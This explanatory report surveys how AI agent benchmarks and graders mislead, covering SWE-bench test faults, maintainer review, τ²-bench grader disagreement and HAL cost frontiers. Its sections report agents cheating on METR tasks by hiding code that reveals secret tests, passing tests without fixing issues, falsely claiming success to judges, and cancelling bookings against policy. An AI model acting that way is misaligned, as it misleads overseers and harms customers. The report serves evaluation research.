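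Reviewers rejected some patches for poor code quality, such as verbose code or disregard for the project's standards. Others fixed the issue but broke other code, or passed the tests without fixing the issue. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its patches passed the tests without properly fixing the issue. Reviewers accepted few more patches from Claude 4 Opus than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its rejected patches failed only on code quality. This is an improvement for teams that use these agents, because a developer can often tidy a clumsy patch faster than write a new one.

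The gap also varied by project. It was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. One person reviewed all the pytest patches, so the large gap there could reflect a strict reviewer as easily as a demanding project.

METR does not conclude that agents cannot write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after review. Better instructions might well remove many of the quality problems. The study also used a single harness, and its newest model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, dates from September 2025, so the size of the gap for current agents is unknown.

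### Whether the gap changes the order of the models

METR's results by model suggest that maintainers mark some agents down more than others, so the gap between benchmark scores and maintainers' judgments could matter to someone choosing between agents. The results include a time horizon for each model, which is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. Task length is measured by how long a person would need.

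| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 4 Opus | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Claude 4.5 Sonnet ranks first by both the tests and the maintainers' decisions. GPT-5 ranks second by the tests but ties for last by the maintainers' decisions, and METR describes its code quality as substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models. A team that chose GPT-5 over Claude 3.7 Sonnet because of its test results might therefore have received fewer usable patches.

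This is weak evidence about the order, though. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified cover a narrow range of lengths, so METR had to extrapolate to estimate the horizons, and it is confident only that the tests give much longer horizons. Five models are also too few to show how often the order changes. But the last three models in the table each passed between 60 and 63 of the 95 tasks, a difference well within the margin of error, so a moderate difference in code quality could easily reorder them.

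METR also tested whether the gap between the test pass rate and the maintainers' acceptance rate is growing. The acceptance rate rose by 9.6 percentage points a year less than the pass rate (standard error 5.5), which METR treats as only suggestive. When METR left out GPT-5, which was not the leading model on this benchmark at its release, the difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). For scikit-learn alone, the acceptance rate rose faster than the pass rate.

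All these comparisons assume that maintainers would turn down any patch that fails the tests. When METR checked 31 such patches, covering 27 issues, the reviewers found that a valid fix had failed the tests for only one issue. But METR didn't choose those patches at random, and audits of the tests suggest that valid fixes fail more often than that.

### Tests that reject correct fixes

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures. It had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its older model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in the tests or the description for 59.4% of these tasks.

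In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required the fix to be written in one specific way. For example, the tests for a task from pylint, a program that checks code, import a function called `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the issue, so a working fix that uses a different name fails immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that the description left out. The description of one task from the mathematics library sympy covers a single fault, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three.

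The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which were ones that o3 often failed. Tests that reject correct fixes can cause such failures, so the audited tasks were more likely to have them than the other 362, which o3 solved consistently. The audit found faults in about 82 tasks, so at least 16% or so of the 500 are faulty. That is well above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had estimated earlier.

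If no agent could solve any of those 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be about 84%. But an agent can pass an unfair test if its model saw the original fix during training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One required an `edit_only` parameter that the task description didn't specify. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django, a toolkit for building websites, had added this parameter in version 4.1. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of some original fixes from memory. A lead of a few points near the top of the ranking could therefore come from better recall.

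OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, which has longer tasks in several programming languages. In eight months, the pass rate of leading models on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI audited this benchmark too, and published the results in July 2026 as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the public set), and panels of five engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. Unlike the February figure, this is a share of the whole public set, although the audit could have missed faults in tasks the filter did not flag.

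OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) searched both benchmarks for overly strict tests without first selecting the hard tasks. The researchers gave two language models each task's description and tests, and flagged the task if both models predicted that some reasonable, correct fix would fail. On tasks with known answers, this method caught 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in the public part of SWE-bench Pro. One flagged task is to stop Django from crashing when somebody enters an enormous year, but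 the tests require the exact result "0-0-0", which the description doesn't mention.

To check the flags, Aggarwal and Hu had a language model loosen the flagged tests, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed the original versions. Of these, 61% passed. Loosening any test would let some failed patches pass. When the researchers made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches for those tasks passed. If every newly passing patch on the flagged tasks were correct, each of the 30 leading agents would gain between 33 and 60 tasks. Aggarwal and Hu call this an upper bound, since a patch can pass a looser test and still be wrong. In their preprint, Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the judges and also loosened the tests, so the check is not independent.

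Even if many of these patches resolve their issues, maintainers might still object to their style. Loosening the tests could therefore widen METR's gap between the pass rate and maintainers' acceptance rate, because any newly passing patch that maintainers would still reject raises only the pass rate.

### Tests that accept wrong fixes

A test suite can also be too weak. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for wrong patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified. They had a language model write tests for fix-related code that the existing tests never ran. The model also wrote deliberately wrong patches that passed all the existing tests, then wrote new tests to catch them. The strengthened suites rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously passing patches, or about 20%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. The researchers examined 100 of the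 rejected patches and classified 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes.

Yu and colleagues' main example shows how hard it is to decide what counts as wrong. The task is to change how Django passes a password to a database program. The original test uses only text passwords. Yu and colleagues added a test with another type of value, such as a whole number, and 25 patches failed because they didn't convert it to text. The original fix does convert it, but the brief task description doesn't mention numbers. By Aggarwal and Hu's standard, one could reasonably call the new test too strict. Yu and colleagues did find that 53 of their augmented suites required details specific to the original fix, and they corrected those before reporting the results.

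The studies correct the tests in opposite directions, and both report major changes in the ranking:

| Change to the tests | Effect on the scores of 30 leading agents | Agents that changed rank |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues add tests | Down 14.6 points on average | 30 |
| Aggarwal and Hu loosen tests | Up by 6.6 to 12 points at most | 28 |

Counting the agents that change rank overstates how much the ranking changed, because many agents have almost the same score. *UTBoost* (2025), an earlier effort to add tests, found 169 wrong patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified. When Yu and colleagues applied its tests to the same 30 agents, scores fell by only 0.7 points on average, yet 24 agents changed rank. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. The correlation fell to 0.82 when Yu and colleagues used their own, stronger tests. Most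 good agents therefore stayed above most weaker ones, but the original tests were a poor guide to which of the leading agents was best.

### How the treatment of cheating changes a score

An agent can also pass a test without doing the task. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its own software tasks in June, it detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests.

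METR calculated the time horizon with three different rules for these attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The estimates differ so much because a cheating attempt doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task honestly. METR's standard rule is to count the attempt as a failure, which assumes that the model could not have. Counting it as a success assumes that the model could have, and gives a result far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably. Discarding the attempts avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

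The choice also affects the model's rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the standard rule puts GPT-5.6 Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. METR doesn't consider any of the three values a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark results and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

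The standard rule also depends on detecting cheating, since an undetected cheat counts as a success. Buntz (2026) reported in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that a team at the University of California, Berkeley, got perfect or near-perfect scores on several agent benchmarks without solving any tasks.

### What remains of the case for executable tests

Despite these faults, tests are much better than checking whether an agent has finished. Mehta ran four models five times each on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 submitted a patch in every run, but passed the tests in only 44% of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a patch in 70% of runs and passed in 50%. A company that tracked only how often runs finished would have ranked GPT-5 first and Gemini last. On 19 tasks, GPT-5 submitted a patch in all five runs and failed the tests every time, which that company would have seen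 as perfect reliability.

Mehta treats the tests as the standard of correctness, so some of those failures may be correct fixes that the tests rejected. All four models failed on the same eight tasks, which Mehta attributes to issues that are easy to misread. Overly strict tests could also explain this. Aggarwal and Hu flagged 85% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that none of the 30 leading agents had solved. Even so, strict tests probably don't explain the whole gap between submitting a patch in every run and passing in fewer than half.

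Tests also cost little to run and give consistent results, whereas METR's reviewers rejected about a third of the human patches their projects had already merged. But the people who wrote the tests decided how strict to make them, and they usually wrote them to confirm one particular fix rather than to judge every possible one.

The best argument for tests may be that researchers can repair them. Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 251 tasks for $4.98 per task, or about $1,250 in total, excluding the time they spent on manual checks. They could then regrade thousands of stored patches without rerunning any agent. A faulty human review is harder to correct, because someone has to repeat it. But repairing tests also takes judgement, since a stricter test may reject good work and a looser one may accept bad work.

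Newer benchmarks try to measure more directly whether maintainers would accept an agent's code. FrontierCode, from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, combines tests with written criteria. More than 20 maintainers wrote its 150 tasks and defined what they would merge, spending over 40 hours on each task, according to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*. An agent gets a weighted score for meeting the criteria but scores zero if it fails any that the maintainers consider essential, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. By Cognition's own figures, the rate at which FrontierCode's grading accepts bad work (its false-positive rate) is 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's. A language model judges some of the criteria, which adds the problem of disagreement between graders.

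Acceptance by maintainers isn't a perfect standard either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 fixes that coding agents had written to make software faster and maintainers had merged. Only 18 delivered the improvement by the researchers' criterion, while nine had no significant benefit or made performance worse. A well-designed automated measurement would have been better evidence of a speedup than the decision to merge.

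A team choosing a coding agent can use both tests and maintainer review. Tests can eliminate agents that rarely produce working code, and they are fast enough to score the hundreds of new agents that some developers evolve on SWE-bench. The team's own maintainers could then review the finalists' patches without knowing which agent wrote them. With 30 patches from each of two agents and acceptance rates near 50%, the rates would have to differ by about 25 percentage points to stand out clearly from chance. With 100 patches from each, a difference of about 14 points would be enough, but the maintainers would have to read 200 patches.

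## Three evaluators applied to the same customer-service runs

A customer-service agent that wrongly cancels a flight changes the airline's records immediately, whereas a maintainer can reject a bad patch before it does any harm. The agent has to follow the company's rules as well as satisfy the customer, and different graders may check only one of the two. In the single-author preprint *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) applied three kinds of grader to the same 2,160 customer-service runs. The benchmark's score matched a judging model's verdict on only 56.2% of them.

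### A simulated customer and a written policy

The runs use τ²-bench (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark in which one language model is the agent under test and another plays a customer. The customer model follows a script that gives a name, a reason for calling and instructions such as how to react to a refusal. The agent has tools for reading and changing a database, and must follow a written policy. With GPT-4.1 in both roles, a task costs about 15 cents.

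The airline policy forbids the agent from cancelling a booking if the passenger has already flown part of it. Otherwise, the agent may cancel only if the booking is less than 24 hours old, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or the customer's insurance covers the reason. The cancellation tool doesn't check these rules, so a forbidden cancellation goes through.

After the conversation, the benchmark's own grader compares the outcome with an answer key. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) explains that a pass in the airline and retail tasks requires both a correct final database and evidence that the agent gave the customer all the essential information. Im calls this native scoring.

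The answer key can be wrong too. On its *Benchmark* page for τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, Princeton HAL reports known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. It also reports that some answer keys required the agent to cancel flights against policy. Barres and colleagues reviewed and revised the tasks for τ²-bench, so the current version probably has fewer faults.

### How Im graded the runs

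Im used 50 airline tasks and 40 retail tasks, with agents based on GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. Each agent attempted each task three times without safeguards and three times at each of three safeguard levels, for a total of 2,160 runs. Im calls the three scoring methods evaluators, although they use the same tasks and differ only in the grader.

Native scoring uses the full answer key. The judging model, GPT-4.1 mini, reads the customer's script, the conversation and the log of tool calls, then returns pass or fail. It receives neither the answer key nor the policy, though Im also tested a version with the policy.

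The third grader is a simple rule that Im calls the boundary evaluator. It concerns the moment when an agent commits to an action by changing the database. The rule compares two facts, whether the answer key expects any change and whether the log shows one:

| | Agent changed the database | Agent changed nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Change expected | Correct action | Missed action |
| No change expected | Premature commitment | Correct refusal |

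This commitment check needs no language model, but it doesn't verify that the agent made the right change. If a customer wants to exchange a shirt and the agent exchanges the shoes, the check records a correct action.

### One cancellation and three verdicts

Im describes a run in which an agent based on GPT-4.1 mini cancels a reservation against policy. The run's identifier suggests that it is airline task 1, whose script appears in EvalScope's *τ²-bench* documentation. The customer, Raj Sanchez, wants to cancel a trip from Philadelphia to LaGuardia that he booked more than 24 hours ago. If the agent refuses, he is supposed to claim that a representative already approved the cancellation. According to the answer key, the agent should look up the customer and the reservation, then change nothing.

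In Im's run, the agent cancels the reservation without establishing that any of the policy's conditions hold, and the conversation ends politely.

| Grader | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Native scoring | The final database and the answer key | Fail, because the reservation should still exist |
| Judging model | The conversation and the customer's aims | Pass |
| Commitment check | No change expected, one change made | Premature commitment |

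The judge's verdict is understandable, since the customer got what he asked for and the judge wasn't given the policy. But the judge also passed runs where customers didn't get what they wanted. In one retail run, a customer asked for a legitimate change to an order. A safeguard blocked it because the model that checked the agent's actions received only the first 800 characters of the order record, and the order's status came at character 950. The agent changed nothing. Native scoring failed the run, and the judge passed it.

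### How often the graders agreed

| Pair | Same verdict | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Native scoring and judge | 56.2% | 49.6% to 62.7% |
| Native scoring and commitment check | 76.1% | 70.0% to 82.0% |
| Judge and commitment check | 78.2% | 73.2% to 82.9% |
| Judge and the same judge again | 98.2% | 97.5% to 98.8% |

In almost all the disagreements between native scoring and the judge, the judge passed a run that native scoring had failed. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that failed native scoring, and failed only 17 of the 1,153 that passed. Overall, it passed about 96% of runs, compared with 53% for native scoring. A program that passed every run without reading it would have agreed with native scoring 53.4% of the time, almost as often as the judge did.

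The judge's high pass rate also makes its consistency less impressive. A grader that passed 95% of runs at random would give the same verdict twice about 90% of the time. The judge did better than that, so its verdicts weren't random, but a grader that passes nearly everything can be highly consistent without being able to detect failures. Such a grader's scores also leave little room to distinguish a good agent from a bad one.

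### What two human annotators concluded

To find out which grader was right, Im and a colleague independently labelled 120 of the runs without seeing any grader's verdict or the answer key. For each run, they judged whether the agent handled the task correctly (which could mean refusing an illegitimate request), whether it complied with the policy, and whether it was right to change the database or leave it alone. These answers can differ. In the shirt example, the agent might have followed every rule but still got the task and the database decision wrong.

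Im chose the 120 runs to cover different patterns of disagreement, then weighted the results to represent all 2,160:

| Grader | Agreement on task | On policy | On commitment | On all three being correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native scoring | 81.8% | 65.3% | 75.8% | 76.6% |
| Commitment check | 76.6% | 59.5% | 70.8% | 66.4% |
| Judge | 58.4% | 67.2% | 57.5% | 49.6% |
| Judge with policy | 62.2% | 67.1% | 60.0% | 52.1% |
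| Always answer "yes" | 56.8% | 68.8% | 55.6% | Not reported |

Native scoring came closest to the human labels on task and commitment. None of the graders did better on policy than assuming that every agent complied, so a company would have learned almost nothing from them about whether its agent follows the rules.

The human labels for policy are also the least certain. The annotators initially agreed on 65% of the runs, then on 74% after they clarified the criterion and labelled the runs again. Their chance-corrected agreement stayed at about 0.31, compared with 0.69 for task. They settled the remaining differences in a meeting. One annotator designed the study and the other worked at the same company, so outside annotators might have reached different conclusions.

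The study's abstract emphasises 11 runs that the humans confirmed as premature commitments. The commitment check caught all 11, and the judge caught none. But Im counted a run among the 11 only if the humans judged the commitment wrong and the agent had made a change that the answer key did not expect. The check fails every run with an unexpected change, so it was bound to catch all 11. A fairer test is the 53 runs in which the humans judged the commitment wrong for any reason. Native scoring caught 40 of these, the commitment check caught 24, and the judge caught 8. In most of the runs that the check missed, the agent made an expected change but got its content or timing wrong.

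### Why averaging the graders doesn't help

Averaging works when several graders measure the same quality and make independent mistakes. Suppose a grader's score is q + b + e, where q is the quality it measures, b is its consistent bias, and e is an error that varies from one grading to the next. Averaging many scores brings the average of e towards zero but doesn't change the average bias. If the graders measure different qualities, averaging also combines their q terms into a number that may not describe any of those qualities.

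Asking Im's judge for more verdicts would therefore help very little, because its verdicts hardly vary. A majority vote among the three graders would not solve the problem either. Im's figures imply that the vote would match the commitment check in at least 98% of runs, since the judge passes almost everything and native scoring passes almost nothing that the check fails. The vote would discard the extra information in native scoring, because the judge and the check would outvote a native fail in 23% of runs, often where the agent had made some change but not the right one.

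Adding more judging models doesn't reliably solve the problem. Caban cites a preprint in which a panel of three models agreed with human annotators less than a single model did (0.43 versus 0.57, corrected for chance). The humans agreed with each other at 0.84. Models that make similar mistakes can easily confirm one another's errors.

### Judging models and fixed checks on web tasks

Fixed checks have their own bias, which *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) measured on web tasks such as shopping and posting on forums. Six experts labeled 1,302 runs by agents based on four models, and the researchers compared these labels with the verdicts of 12 judging models and with the benchmarks' own rules.

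When the fixed rules passed a run, the experts agreed 83.8% of the time (precision). But the rules passed only 55.9% of the runs the experts considered successful (recall). One agent correctly named Acadia National Park in a full sentence but failed because the rule accepted only the park's name. The most precise judge, based on GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%. The judges often accepted an agent's own account of its work. In one run, the agent put a box of cereal in the shopping cart without buying it, and the judge stated that the agent had bought the cereal.

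A grader that was equally lenient or strict with every agent would still rank them correctly. On WebArena, one of the five benchmarks in the study, neither grader was:

| Agent's model | Success by experts | By fixed rules | By GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 27.6% |

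Both graders ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, contrary to the experts, so two graders can agree on the wrong order. The percentages imply about 78 tasks per agent, so the reversals come from differences of only two or three tasks. On a set of visual web tasks, the judge correctly ranked GPT-4o first, while the fixed rules ranked Claude 3.7 Sonnet first. A developer choosing an agent for those tasks would have done better with the judge, even though it overstated most agents' success rates.

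Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, found a similar weakness on 9,876 τ²-bench runs. In the airline and retail tasks, agents claimed success in almost half of the runs they failed. Advani tested five judging models with several prompts, and none detected these false claims with an AUC above 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing. The judges seemed to rely on how confidently the agent ended the conversation. Simpler detectors, which don't use a language model as a judge, did better.

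### Stronger judges and a rule that combines them

Judges improve with stronger models. Im had GPT-5.6 Sol grade the 120 labelled runs, giving it complete transcripts but no policy. It agreed with the human task labels 73.7% of the time, compared with 60.4% for GPT-4.1 mini under the same conditions, and its errors were no longer skewed towards passing runs. It passed 6 of the 11 premature commitments but caught 34 of the 53 wrong commitments, more than the commitment check did.

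The policy document made Sol much stricter. Sol caught all 11 premature commitments, but it also failed 40 of the 55 runs that the humans considered fully correct, up from 11 without the policy. A company that measured only how many violations its judge caught would have considered this an improvement.

Im didn't test a rule that combined the graders, but the published counts allow a rough estimate for one that fails a run if either the commitment check or Sol without the policy fails it. Unlike an average, this rule doesn't let one grader's pass offset another's fail. The check would add at least the six premature commitments that Sol missed, bringing the total caught to at least 40 of the 53 wrong commitments. Native scoring caught 40. The combined rule would wrongly fail at most 13 of the 55 fully correct runs, compared with 9 for native scoring.

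The estimate comes from a small sample and one supplier's models. Both agents date from April 2025, and newer agents may make different mistakes. Im expects the percentages to differ in other settings. Im also excluded τ²-bench's telecom tasks, in which the customer also has tools.

The customers were simulated as well, and the graders can't correct for that. Barres and colleagues examined 100 airline conversations and found errors by the simulated customer in 47, including 13 that made the task impossible. Im used a smaller model for the customer than they did. Caban also cites a comparison with real people on retail tasks, in which changing the simulator shifted agents' success rates by up to nine percentage points.

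Even the commitment check is harder to apply outside a benchmark than it looks. Im suggests that a company could specify for each type of request whether the agent should change anything. That would not be enough for cancellations, because the airline policy allows some and forbids others. For these, the company could use code to check each booking against the four conditions before the cancellation goes through, which would prevent the error as well as detect it. A judging model is more useful for rules that are hard to code, such as the one against subjective recommendations, provided the company first compares the model's verdicts with human labels on both good and bad runs.

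## The Holistic Agent Leaderboard and the cost of a correct answer

A company that uses an agent to repair code or answer customers pays for every attempt, including the failed ones. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which researchers at Princeton University and elsewhere presented in October 2025, plots each agent's accuracy against its cost instead of merging the two into one score. A company can then decide how much extra accuracy is worth.

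### Why accuracy alone misleads

The argument for controlling cost comes from *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. The paper argued that a narrow focus on accuracy had made agents needlessly complex and expensive, and had led researchers to wrong conclusions about why some agents scored higher than others.

Calling a language model several times can raise accuracy without any improvement in the agent's design, just as pass@k rises with k, provided there is a way to identify a correct answer, such as a test. An elaborate agent that calls the same model twenty times might therefore outscore a simpler one only because of the extra calls.

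*AI Agents That Matter* compared simple methods with complex agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The simple methods, which called a model repeatedly, scored higher and cost much less. In a ranking by accuracy alone, the complex designs would have received credit for accuracy that a few more model calls could achieve.

### Nine models on shared infrastructure

Before HAL, buyers could seldom compare models fairly, because different teams had tested them with different harnesses. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) chose nine benchmarks and nine models, and found only two benchmarks on which anyone had tested four or more of the models with the same harness.

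HAL's software accepts any agent that offers a small standard interface. It runs the agent on a benchmark's tasks, applies the benchmark's grader, and records the tokens and cost of every model call. Spreading the tasks over hundreds of virtual machines cuts evaluation time from weeks to hours. Researchers can change the model, harness or benchmark while keeping the rest of the setup the same.

The HAL team ran 21,730 rollouts in coding, web navigation, science and customer service for about $40,000. The benchmarks include a 50-task subset of SWE-bench Verified and the τ-bench airline tasks, 24 of which have known faults. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, calculated from HAL's figures that a typical run on the SWE-bench subset cost $163 and that costs per task ranged from 8 cents to $32. The team ran most combinations of model and harness only once. It left Claude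 Opus 4.1 out of one web benchmark because testing it there would have cost about $20,000.

### What the charts show

Higher spending often did not bring higher accuracy. The most expensive run was on the frontier of accuracy and cost for only one of the nine benchmarks, and on average less than a third of the models were on it. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which cost 10 cents per million input tokens, was on seven of the nine frontiers. Claude Opus 4.1, at $15 per million, was on one of eight. On a benchmark of scientific data analysis, GPT-5 scored 30% and o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost. Newer models have since overtaken all of these, so the individual rankings now matter less than the pattern.

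HAL's frontier is stricter than the ordinary Pareto frontier because it also leaves out any agent that falls below a straight line between two other agents' points. A buyer can get the average cost and accuracy at any point on that line by randomly splitting tasks between the two agents. In the earlier three-agent example, A solves 80% of tasks at $4 per task and C solves 55% at $0.25. Sending 47% of tasks to A and the rest to C would cost about $2 per task and solve about 67%. B also costs $2 and solves 70%, so it stays on the frontier, but it would drop off if it solved only 65%. HAL also includes a point at zero cost and zero accuracy, since a buyer can decide not to use an agent.

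The choice of harness affected both accuracy and cost. HAL compared specialised harnesses with a general-purpose one on two benchmarks, using the same models. The specialised harness was more accurate in 11 of 12 comparisons on the SWE-bench subset and in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench, but the general-purpose one cost less in 20 of the 24. Accuracy and cost results therefore apply to a model and harness together, and a buyer who changes the harness can't rely on them.

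Kapoor and colleagues also tested whether models did better with more reasoning, the text a model writes to work through a problem before it acts. They compared low or no reasoning with high reasoning for four models, and the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. The abstract describes this as higher effort reducing accuracy in most runs, which overstates the result because the 21 include ties. If reasoning made no difference, slightly more than half of the comparisons would come out equal or lower by chance. The result is therefore better evidence that extra reasoning did not reliably help than that it did harm. The high setting for the Anthropic models was also only 4,096 tokens.

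### Which gains the data can support

Each step up a frontier costs more and brings higher measured accuracy. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) tested whether these gains could be due to chance. Srinivasan and Menzies extracted 58,197 run-task records from HAL's public logs, each covering one run's attempt at one task. Seven benchmarks had sufficiently complete data, which left 20,633 records for the comparison. They redrew the ordinary Pareto frontier for each benchmark, and for 27 of the 35 steps they could not resolve whether the gain was due to chance.

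A step is unresolved when the data can't rule out that both agents have the same chance of success. Srinivasan and Menzies used McNemar's test, which considers only the tasks that one agent solved and the other failed. If the agents are equally good, each of these tasks is equally likely to favour either one, so the probability that five out of five favour the same agent is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25%, which is above the usual 5% limit. For six out of six, it is about 3.1%.

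Two agents therefore need to differ by at least six tasks before the test can separate them. Srinivasan and Menzies used 48 tasks from the SWE-bench subset, so the smallest gap they could detect was 6/48, or 12.5 percentage points. A gap that small would be enough only if the weaker agent solved no task that the stronger one missed. They also set a threshold stricter than 5%, because some of the 5,371 pairs they compared would pass a 5% test by luck.

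On those 48 tasks, the most accurate run cost $170.78. Another run cost $34.16 and solved seven fewer tasks, a gap of 14.6 points. That difference is unresolved, but this doesn't mean the two agents are equally good. The data were sufficient to show that two runs were within ten points of each other for only 4.8% of all pairs on this benchmark. For most unresolved pairs, the difference could still be large enough to matter to a buyer.

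The figure of 27 out of 35 makes the leaderboard look weaker than it is, because neighbours on a frontier often have similar accuracy. Among all pairs of runs on the SWE-bench subset, only 40% were unresolved. Benchmarks with more tasks can also resolve smaller gaps. On USACO, a set of 307 competitive programming problems, all four steps were resolved. AssistantBench contributed 33 tasks, so a gap had to be at least 18.2 points to be resolved, but the best and worst runs were 15.2 points apart, so no two runs could be separated.

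### Errors on the cost axis

Cost looks like the easier axis to measure, since it comes from a bill. But a model provider may charge different prices for text the model reads for the first time, text it reuses from a cache (a store of recently processed text), and text it writes. Srinivasan and Menzies recalculated the cost of each model call from the logged tokens and a standard price list:

C = (I − R − W)p_I + R p_R + W p_W + O p_O

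Here I is the total number of input tokens, of which R came from the cache and W were newly stored there, and O is the number of output tokens. Each p is the corresponding price per token.

HAL published a cost of $489.29 for one 50-task run, 11.7 times the $41.76 that the formula gives. Based on the logs, HAL's records appear to have counted cached tokens twice in this run and in another with an Anthropic model. A buyer who trusted the published figure might have rejected the agent as too expensive.

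Old prices also caused large differences between the published and recalculated costs. In 16 runs with OpenAI's o3, the published costs were five times the recalculated ones because they used the price from before OpenAI cut it by 80%. HAL continued to apply old prices to some runs after the cut. Comparing these figures with the costs of agents at current prices is misleading. Most published costs were close to the recalculated ones, though, with a median ratio of 1.00 across 333 runs. The recalculation also required assumptions where cache records were incomplete, and it excludes the costs of hosting, external tools and human review.

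### Dollars, tokens and seconds

Price cuts don't affect token counts, so HAL also plots accuracy against tokens. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the token frontier for three of eight benchmarks, but on the dollar frontier for only one. The token chart may be more useful to someone studying how models work, and the dollar chart to someone buying them.

HAL doesn't report speed, because running so many tasks at once can cause delays that an ordinary user wouldn't experience. *CUA-Speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that measures speed. The agents operate a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse actions and typing, all on the same kind of virtual machine. The clock starts when the agent receives its instructions and stops when it finishes or reaches the task's limit.

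On a representative set of 50 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday desktop work, four configurations tied for the highest score, 91.6% with partial credit:

| Model and reasoning setting | Seconds per task | Cost per task | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 126.8 | $0.71 | 2,060 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 127.1 | $0.11 | 1,564 |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 136.0 | $0.66 | 3,735 |
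| Gemini 3.8 Flash, medium | 250.1 | $0.22 | 5,365 |

GPT-6 Astra is the fastest of the four and the most expensive. Gemini at medium effort is the slowest and writes the most tokens, but it is the second cheapest. Gemini at low effort is the easy choice here because it is the cheapest and practically as fast as Astra. Astra's 0.3-second lead is meaningless, since the average time of another Astra configuration varied by about two seconds over five repeated runs.

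A model can write fewer tokens and still take longer and cost more. At low effort, the older Gemini 3 Flash Preview wrote 1,598 tokens per task, compared with 4,125 at medium effort, but it took 492 seconds instead of 268, cost $1.40 instead of $0.59, and scored 33.6% instead of 57.6%. Aggarwal and colleagues found that at low effort the model repeated actions that didn't work, such as trying to enter spreadsheet text with key combinations, and made 56 calls per task instead of about 33. The higher cost probably reflects the screenshots and history the model read at each call, which don't count as written tokens.

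An agent's measured speed also depends on the evaluator. The researchers built a faster connection between agent and desktop that cut processing time outside the agent from 12.7 to 0.3 seconds per task. But with this connection, GPT-6 Astra at low effort slowed from 89.5 to 99.0 seconds per task, and its cost rose from $0.53 to $0.91. Some screenshots arrived before a window had opened, so the agent had to request another. A developer comparing times from two different systems could easily mistake a difference between the systems for a difference between agents.

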